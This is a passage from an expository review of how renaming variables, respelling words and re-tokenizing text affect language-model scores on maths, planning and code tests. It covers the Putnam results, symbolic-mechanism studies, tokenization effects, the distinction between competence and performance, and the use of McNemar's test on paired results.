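| Grok 4 | 60.1 | 59.0 | 56.6 | 55.9 | 55.2 | 45.5 |
| o3 | 51.5 | 52.8 | 47.6 | 49.5 | 46.8 | 38.6 |
| o4-mini | 41.5 | 43.0 | 38.3 | 38.5 | 40.4 | 29.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5 | 23.0 | 22.2 | 21.7 | 21.4 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 6.5 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Average of 18 | 28.3 | 27.5 | 25.6 | 25.4 | 25.1 | 18.3 |

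Renaming alone lowered the average by 0.8 points with descriptive names and by about 3 points with each of the other kinds. Changing the setting lowered it by 10 points. Misleading names lowered the average no more than random strings did, even though calling a volume "surfacearea" could be confusing. Perhaps the problem statement defines each variable clearly enough for the models to ignore the usual meaning of its name.

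The small drops partly reflect low starting scores. GPT-4.1 nano solved only 8.8% of the original Putnam problems and lost 2.2 points with random strings. It lost 21.4 points with random strings on problems from MATH, an easier collection.

Putnam-AXIOM, a 2025 test by Gulati and colleagues, also uses a program to rewrite Putnam problems. As Hao and colleagues point out, it combines different kinds of changes in a single score, so its results can't show how much of a drop comes from renaming the variables.

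### Harder problems and unlucky attempts

Hao and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is carrying a solution plan over to a changed setting. But a changed setting can also make a problem harder. In the buoy example, the plan stays the same, but the answer changes from a simple square root to the solution of a cubic equation, roughly 1.552, so the algebra is messier.

To check for this, they had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compare the difficulty of each original with its rewrite. They gave it both problems and both solutions, but didn't indicate which was the original or how any model had scored. It rated 537 of the rewrites as equally hard, 487 as harder and 27 as easier. On the 537 equally hard pairs, changing the setting lowered the average score by 3.4 points, from 21.5% to 18.1%, while the most harmful kind of renaming lowered it by 2.0 points. Added difficulty therefore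 probably explains a good part of the 10-point drop. Changing the setting still lowered scores more than renaming did, but by a much smaller margin than in the main results.

Hao and colleagues did not have people solve the renamed problems. Renaming leaves the mathematics identical, but strings such as "qzxwvtnp" may cause copying errors, as they may have in the planning tests. Descriptive names are a useful control because they are also long and replace every variable. They did little harm, so length alone can't account for the 3-point drops. The remaining drop could come from the loss of meaning or from strings that are hard to keep track of, and not necessarily from lost memory.

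Another measure in the paper makes renaming look far more harmful. The models failed 30% of the problems they had solved in original form when the new names were descriptive, and 36% when they were random strings. But the average score with descriptive names fell by only 0.8 points, so the models must have newly solved almost as many problems as they newly failed. Most of the 30% is therefore probably chance variation between single attempts. Testing each model twice on the original problems would show how much of it is chance. The difference of about six percentage points between the two kinds of name is a better guide to the harm done by random strings.

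Another experiment also points to chance. Hao and colleagues retested four models on renamed problems that the models had failed after solving the originals, both with and without the opening of an expert's solution. In 90 cases a model succeeded only with the opening, but in 28 it succeeded only without it, so a second attempt was enough. The opening of the model's own earlier solution, translated into the new names, made no reliable difference. One might expect this reminder to help if the new names had merely kept the model from recalling its approach, but it stopped at the first equation and may have revealed too little.

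### What renaming hides from a model's memory

Renaming the variables leaves the rest of a Putnam problem intact. A model that has memorised the buoy problem can still match it by the cylinder and the cones, and the memorised answer is still correct once the model replaces r and h with the new names. A small drop in accuracy under renaming is therefore weak evidence against memorisation. Hao and colleagues argue that models are unlikely to have seen most of the problems, because those from before 2017 come mainly from printed books that the researchers had to scan. This is hard to verify for models whose training data are secret.

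Respelling a language interferes with memory more, because the solver has to give many of the answers in the new spelling. But the English translations stay the same, so a model could still recognise the puzzle and work out how the old spelling maps to the new one. The kernel rewrites are the strictest check, since a remembered answer is usually wrong, but they are also the most likely to change the difficulty. Smaller changes make it easier to keep the difficulty equal, but they also make it easier for a model to use what it remembers.

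Results for newer models on mathematical problems are mixed. Hao and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro 100 of the Putnam problems. Its score fell by 3.5 points with descriptive names, 4.7 with unrelated words, 8.1 with misleading names, 11.8 with random strings and 23.7 with changed settings. Only the last two drops were statistically significant, and the comparisons leave out cases where the model returned no valid solution. By contrast, Golikov and colleagues (2026) made thirteen kinds of change to the text of problems from the AIME, an American school competition, and found frontier models largely resilient.

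## Why scores fall, and how to tell the explanations apart

A drop under renaming shows that the new names lowered the score, but it doesn't show why. There are at least six possible explanations, and each makes a prediction that testers can check:

| Explanation | Prediction | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The model never learned a general procedure | It fails with any new names, however clearly the prompt defines them | Train a small model on known data, then exchange the words' roles |
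| The old words supplied useful information | People lose points too, and definitions restore the score | A glossary; human solvers |
| The new word's usual meaning interferes | Misleading names do more harm than nonce words, and the errors fit the usual meaning | The same problems with nonce words |
| The new strings make awkward or confusable tokens | Random strings do more harm than distinct single-token words | Single-token replacements; the original text split into different tokens |
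| Keeping track of new names uses up working capacity | The drop grows with the number of new names and shrinks with more reasoning | Graded renaming; a higher reasoning limit |
| The model can't retrieve a memorised answer | Only published problems show a drop | Fresh problems |

Several of these can contribute to the same drop.

### Binding new words to roles

If a model failed with every kind of new name, that would suggest it has no general procedure, but the testers may have overlooked some other difficulty. Examining the model's internal workings can give more direct evidence.

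In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, on sequences that followed one of two rules. In an ABA sequence, the third word repeats the first, as in "dax wug dax". In an ABB sequence, it repeats the second, as in "dax wug wug". The model saw two complete sequences and had to finish another by the same rule. The actual prompts used randomly chosen English tokens, so associations between words were no help. The model got 95% right.

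Suppose the prompt contains "dax wug dax", "fep blick fep" and the unfinished "zorb tiv". Yang and colleagues traced the answer to three groups of attention heads, which are components that pass information between positions in the text:

- Symbol abstraction heads detect that the third word repeats the first, and represent it by its role, A.
- Symbolic induction heads use the roles in the complete sequences to predict that another A comes next.
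- Retrieval heads find the word with role A in the unfinished sequence and output "zorb".

To test this account, the researchers compared sequences such as "dax wug dax" and "wug dax dax". Both end in "dax", but the word has role A in the first and role B in the second. Transplanting the output of the abstraction or induction heads between such prompts shifted the model's preference towards the other rule's answer. Disabling any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. Disabling other heads from the same layers had this effect only when almost all the model's heads were disabled.

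This is strong evidence that the model has a procedure for arbitrary words, at least for rules about repetition, but it doesn't show that the model uses the same procedure to plan or to read code. The roles were not completely abstract, since the heads' output kept some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this could explain why models reason differently about different content. If so, internalised structure and lexical anchoring can exist in the same component.

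Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, investigated which kinds of training produce such a procedure. They trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB sequences. They then altered a network's internal values to exchange roles A and B, and counted how often its answer changed to the one for the other rule. The answer changed this way 98% of the time if every token had appeared in both roles during training, but almost never if half the tokens had appeared only as A and the other half only as B. Networks trained with these fixed roles still solved nearly all new problems of the usual kind, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the difference.

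When Li and Webb exchanged the tokens' roles in the test problems, networks trained on 100 tokens with fixed roles failed. Networks trained with larger vocabularies succeeded, even if every token had kept one role in training. Success doesn't prove that a network learned the rule, because it could have sorted the tokens into two classes and chosen the one in the same class as the third token. This shortcut still works after the roles are exchanged.

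With 100 tokens, training on ten rules instead of two also raised the success rate of the internal exchange from 5% to 95%. Continuing to train on two rules long after accuracy had levelled off raised the rate sharply too. A simple network without attention heads reached 100%, so a transformer was not essential. These results agree with those of symbol tuning, in which varied labels made models less dependent on familiar ones. Testers of frontier models can't control the training data this way, so they have to rule out the other explanations one by one.

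### Lost information and interfering meanings

A glossary can show how much of a drop comes from lost information. In *WinoDict*, for example, a definition restored more than half of the points that PaLM had lost. Testers should also add the glossary to the original problems, because extra text alone can lower a score. Testing people provides another check, since lost information should lower their scores too. But people don't read tokens, so if only the models' scores drop, the cause could still be the form of the new words.

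Testers can detect interference by comparing misleading names with nonce words. The clearest case is the exchanged programming operators, which usually lowered scores more than invented signs did. Both kinds of replacement should have similar numbers of tokens and be equally easy to tell apart. Otherwise, a misleading name may look harmless only because it is easier to track than a random string.

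Interference can cause errors even in a model that has learned a general procedure. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe small transformers that learned clock-style arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round after a maximum. The networks first memorised answers and then developed a general method, but the memorised answers kept causing errors on new sums until further training removed them. Millière and Rathkopf compare this to a bilingual child who does badly on a vocabulary test in one language because words from the other intrude.

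### Awkward tokens

Researchers can test the effect of tokens without renaming anything, by splitting the same text differently. A tokenizer normally makes "cat" a single token, but a tester can supply it as "c" and "at". Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, did this to entire prompts from 20 standard tests. The table shows how much of their normal scores three models kept on average, and their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

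| Model | Score kept, random splits | Score kept, single characters | GSM8K, normal | GSM8K, random splits | GSM8K, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 78.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% | 82.0% | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 73.9% | 50.8% | 38.1% |

OLMo's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by 23 points when the words were split into tokens at random, although the words themselves were the same. A drop of that size in a renaming test could therefore come from tokenization alone, at least in a small model. It is hard to say how much of any particular drop tokenization explains. A renaming test usually changes only some of the words, which should make the effect smaller. But a model can often recognise "cat" from its pieces, while the pieces of "xqvzt" don't form a familiar word, which could make the effect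 larger.

Unusual splits can also help. Llama's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits in threes from the right instead of the left. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) found some programming problems that OLMo-2-7B solved only with unusual splits. They also found that different splits of the same prompt produced more similar internal values as training progressed, though some differences remained.

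Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Words, Broken Performance*, tested whether models make more mistakes on ordinary text when its words are badly split by the tokenizer. Their best measure of bad splitting was significantly related to mistakes in 17 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. That measure also reflects how unexpected a word is in its context, so it may partly measure how hard the text is. A simple count of split words was significant in 12 combinations, but so was the total number of tokens. Pawar and colleagues call splitting a weak cause and claim only a correlation.

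A new name that is spelled the same way throughout a test can also be split into different tokens in different places, for example with and without a space in front. Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, asked open models to replace marked words in news articles. Sometimes a model repeated the original word in different tokens, such as "unbelievable" as "un", "bel" and "ievable". They conclude that the model processed the new tokens as a new word. The output doesn't show this, though, and the model may simply have failed to make the replacement.

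Single-token replacements remove most of these problems. Thimmaiah and colleagues used them for invented programming symbols, and GPT-4o-mini's score did not improve. Single-token replacements can still be easy to confuse with one another, as with the near-identical variable names that caused large drops in code tests, so testers need to check for that too.

### Working capacity and memory

A standard transformer does a limited amount of computation before it produces each token. If it has to answer immediately, working out what "harmony" stands for may leave too little computation for the plan. Millière and Rathkopf give an example from Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can repeat its internal computation before answering. It had to complete a sentence about someone who was putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. It preferred "jars" after a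 few repetitions but correctly switched to "glow sticks" after more.

However, more reasoning could also restore a score by letting the model spell out awkward names, correct an old meaning or translate the problem into familiar terms. A more specific control would vary both the number of renamed terms and the reasoning limit. If capacity is the problem, each additional new name should lower the score less when the limit is higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro uses more reasoning on renamed planning tasks, which fits the capacity explanation but doesn't rule out the others.

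Unpublished problems are a better way to test whether scores fall because models can no longer recall memorized answers. Models also did worse on respelled versions of unpublished olympiad problems, so failure to recall answers could not have caused that drop.

### When the score stays the same

A stable score may mean that the model works with the new names directly, or that it translates them back into familiar ones, as Gemini 3.1 Pro apparently did when it recognised Sokoban. Translation requires some grasp of structure, because when random strings replace every name, the model can identify Sokoban only by matching the relations between the unfamiliar terms to relations it already knows. But a model that translates may still be able to solve only familiar problems.

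Millière and Rathkopf argue against dismissing a model's strategy merely because people would use a different one, a mistake they call mechanistic chauvinism. They judge a strategy by how general it is. By that standard, translation alone is not evidence against internalised structure, but it is a limitation if the model fails when there is nothing familiar to translate into.

Testers can check whether a model relies on knowing the original problem by using problems with new rules as well as new names. A model that solves disguised Blocksworld but fails an equally difficult puzzle with invented rules probably depends on knowing Blocksworld. A model that solves both must have a more general ability. Testers need evidence that the two puzzles are equally difficult, such as results from people who have seen neither.

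### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished what someone knows (competence) from what they do on a particular occasion (performance). An English speaker who accidentally says "swimmed" still knows the correct form. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that people who compare humans with machines should make the same distinction.

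Infants look longer at objects that seem to float, which suggests that they know unsupported objects fall and drop their toys only because they lack motor control. A fair test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in case only his vocal tract prevented him from speaking. He learned some signs but not the grammar.

Firestone recommends giving machines the limits people have, giving people the limits machines have, or adapting the task to each. In a renaming test, this could mean letting people use paper if models can write out their reasoning, and choosing names that suit the model's tokenizer. A drop that remains after such changes is stronger evidence that the model lacks the competence being tested.

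Researchers disagree about how to apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models, and *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) notes that even its usefulness for AI is debated. The paper suggests that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it gives to sentences, and its performance in its answers to prompts. A tester could then compare the probabilities of "So Pip is a wug" and an invalid conclusion without asking the model to judge either.

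Millière and Rathkopf point out that researchers often question whether a model's success shows competence but rarely whether its failure shows incompetence. They give the counting difficulty in shuffled-alphabet analogies as an example. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses a related double standard, in which researchers excuse people's mistakes but expect near-perfect scores from models.

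Someone could excuse every failure in this way. Millière and Rathkopf suggest counting a failure against a model's competence only if it comes from the parts of the system that normally produce success. By this test, a drop caused by awkward tokens would usually not count. But if a model plans by recalling which action usually follows "stack", renaming removes the cue that produced its success, so the drop does reveal a limit to its competence. Scores alone often can't distinguish these cases, so studies of internal mechanisms are useful.

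### Renaming and inferential role

Some philosophers, including Robert Brandom, think a word's meaning consists in its role in inference. On this view, part of what "sparrow" means is that "Pip is a sparrow" supports "Pip is a bird" and rules out "Pip is a fish". If "dax" supported exactly the same inferences, it would mean the same as "sparrow". A renaming test with a full glossary would therefore measure whether a model can give a new word the role that the prompt describes. If the new name were misleading, the test would also measure whether the model can set aside the role it learned for that name in training.

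Most renaming tests supply only a small part of the old word's role. "All daxes are wugs" is enough for an inference about Pip, but it leaves out feathers, eggs and nests. A philosopher of this kind would say that the new word has a thinner meaning than "sparrow", and would not expect the model to do as much with it.

Brandom's theory also includes the situations in which someone may properly use a word, such as seeing a sparrow. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that models trained only on text therefore don't fit the theory, though they may fit a narrower version that the paper calls hyper-inferentialism. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes a related worry that inferences with no basis in experience wouldn't connect with the world. Renaming tests can't settle this, because a model can infer that Pip is a wug without being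 able to recognise one.

### What the average hides

Suppose two renaming tests each have 100 problems, and the model's score falls from 80 to 68 in both:

| Result | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in both versions | 65 | 50 |
| Solved only with the original names (lost) | 15 | 30 |
| Solved only with the new names (gained) | 3 | 18 |
| Solved in neither version | 17 | 2 |

Both tests have a drop of 12 points, but the model's result changed on 18 problems in Test A and 48 in Test B. McNemar's test compares the number of losses, b, with the number of gains, c:

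χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c).

For Test A this is 12²/18 = 8.0, and for Test B it is 12²/48 = 3.0. A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, so only Test A gives clear evidence that renaming lowered scores. Comparing the two totals while ignoring the pairing would give a p-value of about 0.05 for both tests.

Problems with the same result in both versions don't enter the formula because they provide no evidence of a difference. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a more cautious form, (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c), which gives 6.7 and 2.5 here. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends an exact test for a decline only. It gives the probability of at least as many losses if a fair coin decided each changed result, which is about 0.004 for Test A and 0.06 for Test B.

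McNemar's test checks only whether losses outnumber gains, so the weaker result for Test B doesn't mean the model is less sensitive to names. The new names may have made many problems harder and many others easier. Some of the changes could also be random, which the tester can check by running the original problems twice.

*TokDrift* measures sensitivity, the share of affected problems whose result changes in either direction. In its tests of code with altered spacing or naming styles, no single alteration changed the models' average accuracy by more than 2.9 points, but the best model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, changed its result on an average of 6.09% of affected problems. The models always output their most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain these changes.

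Testers can also use paired results to see which problems the model solved with the original terms but failed after renaming. If most of these are published problems, memory is a likely cause; if most have many new names, capacity is more likely. Testers should not count several renamed versions of one problem as independent evidence, because a difficulty in the original problem can affect them all.
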